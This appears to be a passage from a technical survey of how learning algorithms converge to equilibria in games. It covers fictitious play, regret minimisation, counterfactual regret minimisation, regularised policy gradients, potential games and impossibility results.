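Rock now ties with scissors and comes first in the order, so round 10 starts a run of seven rocks, followed by nine papers and eleven scissors. After 900 rounds each player has used rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. A best response to that mixture earns only about 0.022 a round, so the average is close to equilibrium. But both players then play rock 61 times in a row, and an outsider who noticed would win nearly all of those rounds.

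Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the average strategies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, not only this one. The gap is the sum of the two players' possible gains, or twice the exploitability. The cumulative gap is the gap of the average strategies multiplied by the number of rounds. To prove convergence, Robinson had to show that the cumulative gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

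The proof is by induction on the size of the game, with the result assumed for every game with fewer actions. It divides play into blocks of L rounds. In some blocks, every action of both players is a best response at some moment. Totals change by a limited amount each round, so at the end of such a block each player's totals lie close together. They also lie on both sides of the value of the game times the number of rounds played, so the cumulative gap is at most a fixed multiple of L, regardless of how many rounds came before.

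In any other block, at least one action is never a best response, so the players are in effect playing a smaller game without that action. By the induction assumption, a long enough block of this kind adds only a small fraction of L to the cumulative gap. The cumulative gap was bounded at the most recent block of the first type and has since grown by only a small fraction of the number of rounds played, so the cumulative gap divided by the total number of rounds is close to zero.

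### How slow fictitious play can be

Robinson's induction also bounds the speed of convergence, but only weakly. With m actions for one player and n for the other, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). If each player has ten actions, cutting this bound to a tenth takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√t, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The same reduction would then take only 100 times as many rounds. Simulations seemed to support the conjecture, and in 1998 Christopher Harris proved that a continuous-time version of the process converges at the faster rate of 1/t.

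*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gave the first counterexample, 55 years after the conjecture. It uses a game with n actions in which the first player wins 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Fictitious play in this game can converge as slowly as t^(−1/n). In the slow run for n actions, one player repeats a single action while the other evens out its counts on the remaining actions, and then both go through the slow run for n − 1 actions.

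This depends on choosing cleverly among tied best responses at every step, which a real player has no reason to do. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random tie-breaking were consistent with Karlin's rate, and in 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that the rate does hold for the same game if each player breaks ties in a fixed order. So a weaker version of the conjecture survived, limited to play with sensible tie-breaking.

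*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted that version too, with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three coupled copies of rock-paper-scissors. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the highest total after t rounds is of order √t, and dividing by t gives Karlin's rate. In Wang's game, play stays in one copy for about t^(2/3) rounds before moving to the next, and the coupling makes each stay behave like a fresh start. Each stay therefore raises the highest total by about the square root of its length, or t^(1/3). There are about t^(1/3) stays, so the highest total reaches about t^(2/3) and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

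Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no exponent works for all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. Each game contains the whole of the previous one. One new action ends a long stretch of play in the old game, and the other new actions restore the old game's relative totals so that another long stretch can begin. At k = 8 the game has 76 actions, and cutting the gap tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. They developed the games with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the construction in Lean. It is still unknown how slow fictitious play can get for a given number of actions, and which games obey Karlin's rate.

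A small change to fictitious play can speed it up. Ordinary fictitious play always adds the newest action to the average with weight 1/t. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the weight that makes the gap smallest at each step, and prove a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game. Always using the best weight gets stuck in rock-paper-scissors, where that weight is sometimes zero. Their first runs escaped only because of rounding errors, which gave them the idea of requiring a small minimum weight. Computing the gap requires knowing both players' strategies, so the method is better suited to solving games than to describing two independent learners.

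These games with slow convergence are all artificial, and the gap still goes to zero in each. But several self-play methods train best responses to mixtures of past policies, much as fictitious play does, and the theory of fictitious play provides no useful general bound on how fast they converge.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Rules designed to keep regret low do come with such a promise. Let x_t and y_t be the players' strategies in round t, let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over T rounds, and let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff. The two regrets are

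R₁ = max over x of Σ u(x, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t)

R₂ = Σ u(x_t, y_t) − min over y of Σ u(x_t, y).

The payoff actually earned appears once with each sign, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so it cancels when we add the regrets. Payoffs are also linear in each player's strategy, which means that playing x against every y_t in turn earns the same as playing x against ȳ for T rounds. Therefore

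(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y).

The right side is the gap of the average strategies. If each player has a regret of at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 200/10,000 = 0.02, and a player who uses its average strategy from then on gets within 0.02 of the value of the game, or better, against any opponent. The derivation holds however the players chose their strategies, but it requires zero-sum payoffs because otherwise the middle terms would not cancel.

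A regret of 100 is realistic. A player using the Hedge rule chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ηS), where S is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η is a step size. With N actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, the regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln N / 2), whatever the opponent does. Over 10,000 rounds, this bound is just under 99 for seven actions and 186 for a thousand. The gap shrinks as 1/√T in every game and grows slowly with the number of actions.

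Fictitious play is Hedge with an infinite step size, so it puts all the probability on the action with the highest total payoff so far. That makes it predictable, and an opponent who knows the rule can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

When both players use a low-regret rule, they can do better than 1/√T, because each faces an opponent that changes slowly. "Optimistic" Hedge counts the latest round's payoffs twice, as a guess at the next round's. According to *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026), this keeps each player's regret below a constant of order log(mn) however long play lasts, so the gap of the average strategies falls as 1/T. The same paper proves that no deterministic rule can improve much on this, because for a wide range of m and n, every such rule has a game in which at least one player's regret reaches order √(log m · log n).

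### Why the last policy can spiral away

Low regret says nothing about where the strategies are when training stops. The simplest example has two players who each choose a number. The first chooses x and wants xy to be large, and the second chooses y and wants it to be small. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Suppose that both repeatedly take a small step in the direction that improves their own result, with step size 0.1:

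x ← x + 0.1y, y ← y − 0.1x.

Each step moves at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. Starting from (1, 0), the players circle the equilibrium and are about 1.64 away from it after 100 steps. The average of the 100 positions is only about 0.26 away, because points on opposite sides of the equilibrium cancel.

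Mixed strategies can't grow without bound, since probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but they can cycle in the same way. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that the learning dynamics behind standard policy-gradient methods can cycle both in games defined by a payoff table and in multi-step games with hidden information.

Regularisation cures this by pulling each player towards a reference point. Take (0, 0) as the reference and give the pull a strength of 0.5:

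x ← x + 0.1(y − 0.5x), y ← y − 0.1(x + 0.5y).

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125, and after 100 steps the players are about 0.01 from the equilibrium.

The second cure is optimism, as in optimistic Hedge. Each player steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, in effect reacting to where the opponent seems to be heading. In the example, the distance falls to about 0.61 after 100 steps and to 0.006 after 1,000. This is slower than the regularised version, but it needs no reference point.

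Regularisation looked better here partly because the reference point was the equilibrium. If the pull is towards (1, 0) instead, play settles at (0.2, −0.4), about 0.45 from the equilibrium. The players have solved a different game, in which straying from the reference is penalised. In games where players choose probabilities over actions, a reference that gives every action equal probability causes a similar shift unless the equilibrium is also uniform.

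There are two ways to remove the shift. One is to weaken the pull over time. At a strength of 0.05, the resting point is only 0.05 away from the equilibrium, but with a step size of 0.1, play doesn't settle there. Its squared distance from the resting point grows by a factor of 1.000025 at each step. The step size therefore has to shrink along with the pull, which slows training.

The other way is to keep the pull strong and, each time play settles, make the resting point the new reference. In the example, each repetition multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.447, so the successive resting points are 0.45, 0.20, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02 away.

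Last play can also need far more data than average play. If each player sees only its own payoff in each round, the average strategies can reach a gap of order T^(−1/2) after T rounds. For last play, *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that independent learners can't do better than order T^(−1/4). Near a mixed equilibrium, the actions in use earn almost the same payoff, so a player who stays close to it learns little about which way to correct its strategy. At these rates, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds for average play and 10,000 times as many for last play.

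*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors, using a regulariser that grows without bound as the probability of any action approaches zero. Players who also see their opponent's actions can largely avoid this slow convergence. For games with d actions per player, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) brings play in round t to within about √(d/t) of equilibrium. In self-play, a developer's program sees both sides' actions, so the slower limit needn't apply to it.

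### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Running Hedge over complete plans of play is infeasible in poker, since even a player who faces only 20 situations with two options each has over a million plans. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead runs a small regret-minimising learner at every information set. For the player in this example, it stores 40 running totals, one for each option.

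Each learner judges its actions by their counterfactual value. This is the expected payoff from taking the action at a given point in the game, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's strategy lead there. It leaves out the learner's own probability of getting there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this omission keeps the learner updating at information sets it rarely visits under its current strategy.

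Take a poker game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, in which each player puts in 1 before the deal. Our player holds the queen and faces a bet of 1. The opponent always bets with the king and bluffs half the time with the jack. Each of the two deals has probability 1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding loses 1 in either case:

value of calling = 1/6 × 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 1 × (−2) = −1/6

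value of folding = 1/6 × 1/2 × (−1) + 1/6 × 1 × (−1) = −1/4.

If the player currently calls half the time, it averages −5/24 here, so the regret for calling rises by 1/24 and the regret for folding falls by 1/24. CFR usually turns regrets into a strategy by regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero. If this is the first round, the player will call every time in the next one. Bluffing with the jack then loses money, so the opponent's learner for the jack bluffs less. Once it bluffs a third of the time, calling and folding are worth the same, and neither gains regret.

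Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. This holds because any better plan must act differently at some information sets, and its advantage is the sum of the gains at each of them. Every local regret grows no faster than √T, so the total does too, and by the derivation above the average strategies approach equilibrium. The proof assumes that players never forget what they knew or did. The average must also weight each round's behaviour at an information set by how likely the player's own strategy was to reach that set in that round.

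A later version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every update. An action that did badly for thousands of rounds can then be played again as soon as it starts doing well, without waiting for its total to climb back above zero. CFR+ also updates the players in turn. This works well in poker programs, but *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) warns that proofs for simultaneous updates don't automatically apply.

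Regret matching also tends to beat optimistic methods on benchmark games, although the optimistic methods have better worst-case guarantees. Theorists have been trying to combine the practical performance of the first with the guarantees of the second. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) adds to regret matching the optimistic guess that the next round's payoffs will resemble the last round's, and proves that regret stays bounded. It extends its convergence result to CFR for games that have an equilibrium in which play reaches every information set with positive probability. Many equilibria don't meet that condition, because good players avoid some situations.

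### Guarantees for regularised policy gradients

CFR suits neural networks poorly for two reasons, which Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) give in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. The first is that CFR relies on averaging strategies, and averaging the weights of many networks doesn't give the average of their strategies. Developers must either store many old copies and pick one at random for each game, or train a second network to imitate the average, which adds errors.

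The other problem is estimating counterfactual values from sampled games. Since these values leave out the player's own probability of reaching a situation, the algorithm has to divide by it. If the player gets there once in a thousand games, the algorithm multiplies the result by a thousand, so the estimates vary widely. Exploring all of a player's options at each step avoids the division but visits far too much of the game tree. In the board game Stratego, this would mean visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets per iteration, according to Liu and colleagues, compared with at most 4,000 for one sampled game.

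Their own algorithm, QFR, learns from ordinary sampled games without the division. They prove that, with high probability, at least one of the policies it produces in T rounds is close to a regularised equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. This is "best-iterate" convergence, which lies between a guarantee for the average policy and one for the last policy. A developer still has to find the good policy by measuring exploitability during training. The regularised equilibrium is also exploitable in the original game, by an amount proportional to the strength of the regularisation.

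The proof has three main conditions. Every policy must keep a minimum amount of exploration, so that play reaches every information set with positive probability. The step sizes must be below constants that depend on the game. They must also be smaller near the start of the game than later on, so that early decisions stay nearly fixed while later ones adapt to them. Liu and colleagues ignored the last condition in their experiments on small games and used one step size everywhere. QFR still had lower exploitability than the sampled versions of CFR and CFR+ in all four games.

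Other methods remove the shift that regularisation causes. In Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), a player is penalised when it takes an action more often than its reference policy would, and its opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. R-NaD periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, as in the moving-reference example. *NashDreamer* contrasts this with magnetic mirror descent, which keeps a fixed reference. That method provably converges only to a quantal response equilibrium, where players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones, so some exploitability remains.

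*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a moving reference, each renewal brings the players strictly closer to an equilibrium, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, until they reach one. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every complete plan positive probability and that play settles fully between renewals. It covers only mixtures over complete plans, and the number of these plans grows very quickly with the size of the game.

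### What neural-network training breaks

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm they run has no convergence guarantee. Their theorem covers mixtures over complete plans, but the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions at each information set. It also changes the reference after a fixed number of updates, whether or not play has settled. The theorem also excludes equilibria that give some actions zero probability, as the equilibria of real games often do. R-NaD's guarantee likewise doesn't cover the algorithm used in practice, because it assumes an exact solution in each round. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that such proofs apply to strategies written as mixtures over plans or as probabilities of whole sequences of actions. Training with probabilities at each information set nevertheless works surprisingly well in games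 as large as Stratego.

Small errors in payoff estimates would not by themselves invalidate the theory. If a learner's estimate of every action's payoff is off by at most δ in each round, its true regret exceeds its measured regret by at most 2δ per round. For two such learners, the errors therefore add at most 4δ to the equilibrium gap of their average strategies. With δ = 0.01, the errors might keep the averages as far as 0.04 from equilibrium however long training lasts, but no further.

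With a neural network, though, nobody knows δ. The network may be accurate in situations that come up often and badly wrong in situations its current policy avoids, and an opponent looking for weaknesses will steer the game there. Forced exploration helps less than the proofs suggest, because a large game has far too many information sets to visit even once. The proofs for QFR and CFR also assume that the policy at each information set can change separately, but updating a network for one situation changes its behaviour in many others.

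Sampling noise is a further problem. Players keep randomising their actions in a mixed equilibrium, and Fan and Farina show that the usual estimate of how good an action was picks up noise from the random actions that follow it. This happens even when the network's value estimates are perfect. Their method averages over those later actions and lowers exploitability by more than 15% on three mid-sized games. They also state that no general convergence theorem covers either their method or the widely used algorithm it builds on, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), when neural networks represent the policies.

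Experiments suggest that the theory is still a good guide to design. Yu and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation in two small poker games and found that noise disrupted training when regularisation was too weak. Too much regularisation slowed the moving-reference methods and left the fixed-reference method further from equilibrium, as the theory predicts. Their algorithm matched or beat four others on exploitability in games of up to 27 million information sets, and never diverged.

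A stronger theoretical guarantee did not always mean better results. R-NaD has the stronger guarantee, yet it often stalled in the larger games. When Yu and colleagues replaced its update rule with PPO and kept the rest, it nearly caught up in those games but sometimes did worse in the smallest ones.

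## What is proved about learning in all other games

The proofs for two-player zero-sum games depend on one player's gain being the other's loss. Outside those games, low regret guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, and no known learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game fast enough to be practical. Some classes of games are much easier, though.

### Potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. In a potential game, a single function P of all players' actions changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions.

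Suppose the players take turns and switch actions only if they gain by it. Every switch raises P, so play never returns to an earlier combination of actions. Since there are finitely many combinations, the switching must stop, and it can stop only where no player gains by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

The best-known potential games are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal described in 1973. Suppose three warehouse robots each choose one of two aisles. A robot takes 2 minutes for each robot in aisle A, including itself, or 3 minutes for each robot in aisle B. If all three choose A, each takes 6 minutes. The potential is minus the sum of the times the robots would take if they arrived one by one, which is −(2 + 4 + 6) = −12. If one robot moves to B, it takes 3 minutes instead of 6, and the potential rises by the same 3 minutes to −(2 + 4 + 3) = −9. Neither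 of the other robots then gains by moving, because a second robot in B would take 6 minutes instead of 4.

The potential P does not measure how well the players do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, P is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect, so improvement always leads to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, P is 1 when both hunt stag, 0 when they differ and 2 when both hunt hare. Improvement can stop at either equilibrium, and the potential is higher at the hare equilibrium, which both hunters like less.

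The proof also requires the players to move one at a time. If two robots share an aisle and both switch to the other aisle at once, they meet again there, and they can repeat this forever. Players can avoid this problem and still move at the same time if each shifts its probabilities only slightly, in the direction that raises its own payoff. The average potential then rises, because each player's payoff and the average potential have the same slope in that player's probabilities.

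Learning can take a very long time to reach an equilibrium, even when the agents' interests are fully shared. In 2004 Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of problems that can be solved by following a chain of improvements, however long. Monderer and Shapley showed that fictitious play also converges in potential games, but in 2023 Ioannis Panageas and colleagues constructed two-player games with identical payoffs for both players in which the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

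### Games with dominated actions

Learning is also predictable when one action is worse than another whatever the other players do. Suppose action b always earns at least c more than action a, for some c above zero. In every round, the regret for not having played b then rises by at least c more than the regret for not having played a. A low-regret learner keeps its regret for b growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret for a must eventually become negative and stay negative. Regret matching gives zero probability to an action with negative regret.

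Once all players have dropped their dominated actions, other actions may become dominated in the smaller game that remains, and the same argument applies to them. *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen, 2023) gives the general theorem, due to Richard Gibson, for low-regret rules that never play actions with negative regret. If repeated elimination leaves each player with one action, the learners end up playing the game's only equilibrium.

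In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, these learners therefore stop cooperating. In the repeated game, permanent defection doesn't dominate, because an opponent may punish it.

### Multiplayer games made of two-player parts

In a polymatrix game, each pair among many players plays a separate two-player game, and each player uses the same strategy against all its partners. If the payoffs to all players always add up to a constant, low-regret learning works almost as it does for two players, and the players' average strategies together approach a Nash equilibrium. In 2022 Georgios Piliouras and colleagues proved that the players' latest strategies also converge if the players use an optimistic gradient rule.

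The equilibrium may still offer a player little protection after training. In MacQueen's three-player example, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everybody earns zero. If players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses in each of its two-player games. As in the earlier three-player coin game, the equilibrium condition does not rule out this joint switch.

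MacQueen calls the most that a player can lose in this way its "vulnerability", and proves a bound on it for games that come close to splitting up. Suppose that n players' payoffs differ by at most δ from those of a constant-sum polymatrix game. Suppose also that the learned strategies are within γ of equilibrium in each of the two-player parts. Then a player's vulnerability is at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

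This may help explain why self-play does well in multiplayer poker, where the general theory provides no guarantee. MacQueen ran versions of counterfactual regret minimisation 30 times each on three-player versions of two miniature poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. The average bound was about 0.008 payoff units in Kuhn poker and 0.026 in Leduc. These bounds cover only opponents that learned in other runs of the same kind, because the full games do not split as neatly into two-player games. A toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where self-play performed poorly, was not close to any suitable polymatrix game.

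### What low regret gives in every game

In any finite game, if every player has low regret, the frequencies with which each combination of actions was played over T rounds form a joint distribution close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is because a player's gain from committing to one action against this distribution equals its regret for that action divided by T. If regret grows more slowly than T, that gain shrinks towards zero or below.

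The guarantee concerns combinations of actions, and it can fail if one averages each player's strategy separately. MacQueen uses this game as an example:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| B | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose training leads the players to choose A together in half the rounds and B together in the other half. Each earns 0.5 on average, and neither could earn more than 0 by committing to one action. Like the stag hunters' coin toss, this pattern of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

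If the two players independently use their average strategies, each an even mixture of A and B, they fail to coordinate half the time and each earns −0.25 on average. The first player would average 0 by always choosing A, so the pair of average strategies is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium. During training, the players coordinated through their shared history. A developer who deploys the averaged policies separately loses that coordination. This loss is harmless in two-player zero-sum games but not here.

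Play may also approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria without settling on any one of them. MacQueen ran regret matching on a small three-action game and found that the frequencies of play kept cycling, with each cycle much longer than the last, while the gain from committing to an action shrank towards zero.

### Shapley's cycle

That game was a variant of one that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail. A common version of Shapley's game is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and both a loss and a draw earn 0. The two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, since they total 1 when someone wins and 0 when they draw. The only equilibrium is still the even mixture, which earns each player one third of a point per round on average.

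In fictitious play, each player chooses whatever beats the opponent's most frequent action so far. Suppose the players start with different actions and keep their current action when there is a tie.

| Rounds | First player | Second player | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Second |
| 2–3 | Scissors | Paper | First |
| 4–7 | Scissors | Rock | Second |
| 8–14 | Paper | Rock | First |
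| 15–26 | Paper | Scissors | Second |
| 27–45 | Rock | Scissors | First |
| 46–74 | Rock | Paper | Second |

The pattern then repeats, with each stretch roughly one and a half times as long as the one before. A player needs more and more rounds to outweigh its earlier moves, so even the averages never settle. After 118 rounds, the second player has used paper in 64% of them. After 282 rounds it has used rock in 62%, and after 641 it has used scissors in 61%.

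The players are doing well by the weaker standard, though. After 641 rounds, the first player has averaged 0.60 a round and the second 0.40, while their best fixed actions would have averaged 0.61 and 0.41. Failing to converge has also left both better off, because they never draw and so average more than the one third they would get at the Nash equilibrium.

### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

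Shapley's example shows that one learning rule can fail. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved a much broader result in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning process "uncoupled" if the way each player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs, as with agents that learn only from their own rewards. They proved that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

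The theorem concerns deterministic processes whose next move depends only on the players' current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), showed that its conclusion can fail for processes that use randomness and a little memory. If a game has a pure equilibrium, players who remember the last two rounds can find one with probability 1. For example, a player can repeat its action if everybody did the same thing in both rounds and its own action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once all players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it.

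This is closer to blind search than to learning. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations to search, and possibly only one of them is an equilibrium. The other way around the theorem is to give up uncoupledness, which means letting each agent's updates depend on the other agents' reward functions. A developer who trains all the agents in one program can do this, although finding an equilibrium can still take a lot of computation. Separately owned agents that meet in a market usually can't use one another's reward functions.

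### A game in which no rule converges to exactly the equilibria

Knowing everybody's payoffs does not remove every obstacle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, studied rules that move the players continuously from any set of mixed strategies to the next, with no randomness and no memory. The rules may use any information about the game and any amount of computation. The proof uses this game, which comes from earlier work by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

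| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. In the order AA, AC, BC, BB, CB, CA and back to AA, each cell differs from the next in one player's action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions. Every mixture of two neighboring cells is therefore also an equilibrium, and together these equilibria form a closed loop.

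The space of all mixed strategies, by contrast, is a solid block without holes. A rule that drew every starting point steadily onto the loop would in effect shrink this block continuously onto the loop, which is impossible for the same topological reason that a disc can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. Some starting points must therefore end up elsewhere, or the players must sometimes leave an equilibrium after reaching it.

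The theorem rules out only learning rules whose "chain recurrent" points are exactly the game's equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it when arbitrarily small errors are allowed along the way. Even in this game, a rule that always moves play straight toward one chosen equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every starting point. That rule doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because play that starts at any other equilibrium leaves it and doesn't return.

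The game is also degenerate, meaning that coincidences in its payoffs create more best responses than usual. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and Milionis and colleagues show that a rule meeting their condition exists for all of them. Under this rule, the players move in a straight line towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total they could gain by switching to best responses. That gain is zero at every equilibrium, so players who start at a different equilibrium stay there.

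The theorem still holds for approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it applies to the set of all ε-equilibria for small ε, up to about 0.09. This version also covers all games whose payoffs are close enough to those in the table, so it no longer depends on a coincidence. But the requirement is again that play recur at all the approximate equilibria and nowhere else. The theorem is therefore little obstacle to a developer who needs to reach only one equilibrium and doesn't mind which.

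### Rules that converge but are too hard to compute

To use the straight-line rule, one must already know an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras asked in February 2026 whether every convergent rule has a similar problem. They call a rule "locally tractable" if one can compute each step in polynomial time, even if the number of steps is enormous.

Biggar and colleagues prove that computing even one step of the straight-line rule is hard. The step's direction defines a line through the chosen equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast way to find an equilibrium of the game, and to solve every other problem in PPAD, the class of search problems to which finding an equilibrium belongs.

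They also construct a less direct rule, which divides the strategy space into an odd number of regions, each with its own equilibrium, and bends the directions of movement so that they match at the borders. In a game with one equilibrium, the direction at every point is straight towards it, but in a game with several, the direction at a randomly chosen point almost never points at any of them. Computing the direction at one random point and checking for an equilibrium along that line would therefore reveal whether the equilibrium is unique. Deciding uniqueness is NP-hard, so a fast way to compute this rule would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

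Another of their results concerns rules with a measure of progress, a number that improves at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. In potential games, the potential P is this measure. If both the rule and the measure were easy to compute in every game, a Nash equilibrium could be found by following a chain of improvements, and every PPAD problem would also belong to PLS, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

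These results led Biggar and colleagues to their Impossibility Conjecture: if some locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD, meaning every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. The known hardness of computing equilibria does not prove the conjecture, because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might need exponentially many of them.

Biggar and colleagues left the conjecture open and explained why the usual method of proof is unlikely to work. That method is to assume that a convergent rule exists, ask for its direction at a limited number of points, and use the answers to find an equilibrium. But an adversary could answer each question with a tiny step in a direction the questioner could have computed without asking, and then define the rule at all other points so that it converges and agrees with every answer. The questioner would therefore learn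 nothing about where the equilibrium is.

Some researchers take the evidence so far as a reason to stop using Nash equilibrium to predict what players will do. They instead study where a standard learning process, the replicator dynamic (the continuous-time version of Hedge), leads from various starting points. This describes training more directly, but the answer may be hard to interpret. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that the replicator dynamic in a suitably chosen two-player game can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. One of their examples reproduces the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system from weather modelling, while the players' regret still vanishes.

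### Which mixed equilibria agents can learn

The impossibility results apply to rules that must work in every game. Results on which equilibria ordinary learners can reach and hold are clearest for strict equilibria, where each player has a single best action given what the others do. Many learning rules return to a strict equilibrium after a small disturbance, and under standard rules no other kind of equilibrium has this property. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium, so an equilibrium can be easy to learn and still be bad for the players.

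Mixed equilibria are harder to learn. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) gives a condition under which agents can learn them, and links it to whether all the players could do better by acting together. For example, in a game with two players and two actions each, let x be the difference between the first player's current and equilibrium probabilities of choosing their first action, and let y be the same difference for the second player. Apart from terms that a player can't influence, the first player's payoff is axy and the second's is bxy, for some constants a and b. If both follow their own payoff gradients, x changes at the rate ay and y at the rate bx.

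Suppose first that a and b have opposite signs. The players circle the equilibrium, as in the zero-sum example of the previous section. They can't both gain by moving away from it, because whenever axy is positive, bxy is negative.

If a and b have the same sign, almost any small disturbance grows and the players move away from the equilibrium. Both can also gain by moving away together in the right direction. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is an example, with a = b = 3. Both hunters earn 3 at this equilibrium and would earn 4 if both hunted stag.

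So and Ma extend this to any number of players and actions. A player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the growth rates in all directions around a mixed equilibrium add up to zero. Play therefore either moves away in some direction or only circles. They call an equilibrium "uniformly stable" if play only circles no matter how the players scale and combine the parts of their own updates. If the same condition holds at all nearby strategies, no small joint change makes every player strictly better off.

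Players who circle an equilibrium do not converge to it, but smoothing can make them spiral inward. In So and Ma's learning rule, each player moves a small fraction of the way towards a softened best response, which still gives some probability to worse actions. As with regularisation in zero-sum games, less softening brings the point where play settles closer to the true equilibrium but requires smaller steps. If the players start close enough to the equilibrium, they approach it at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. If a mixed equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some versions of the rule fail to settle near it however small the steps. So and Ma believe that almost all versions fail, but they have not proved it.

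"Collectively rational" has a narrow meaning here because the theorem leaves out the parts of a player's payoff that the player can't influence. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If each player also loses 10 whenever the other shows heads, neither can affect its own added loss, so learning proceeds as before and the even mixture remains learnable. Each player then loses 5 on average, although if both always showed tails, one would win 1 and the other would lose only 1. A learnable mixed equilibrium can still be bad for all the agents when each agent's updates don't account for the harm it does to the others.

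### Guarantees by type of game

| Type of game | Average play | Last play |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Approaches equilibrium under any low-regret rule | Can cycle under simple rules; converges under suitable regularised or optimistic ones |
| Constant-sum polymatrix | Approaches equilibrium under any low-regret rule, but may be vulnerable to new opponents | Converges under optimistic gradient rules |
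| Potential | Approaches equilibrium under fictitious play, sometimes exponentially slowly | Stops at a pure equilibrium if players improve one at a time, though not always at the best one |
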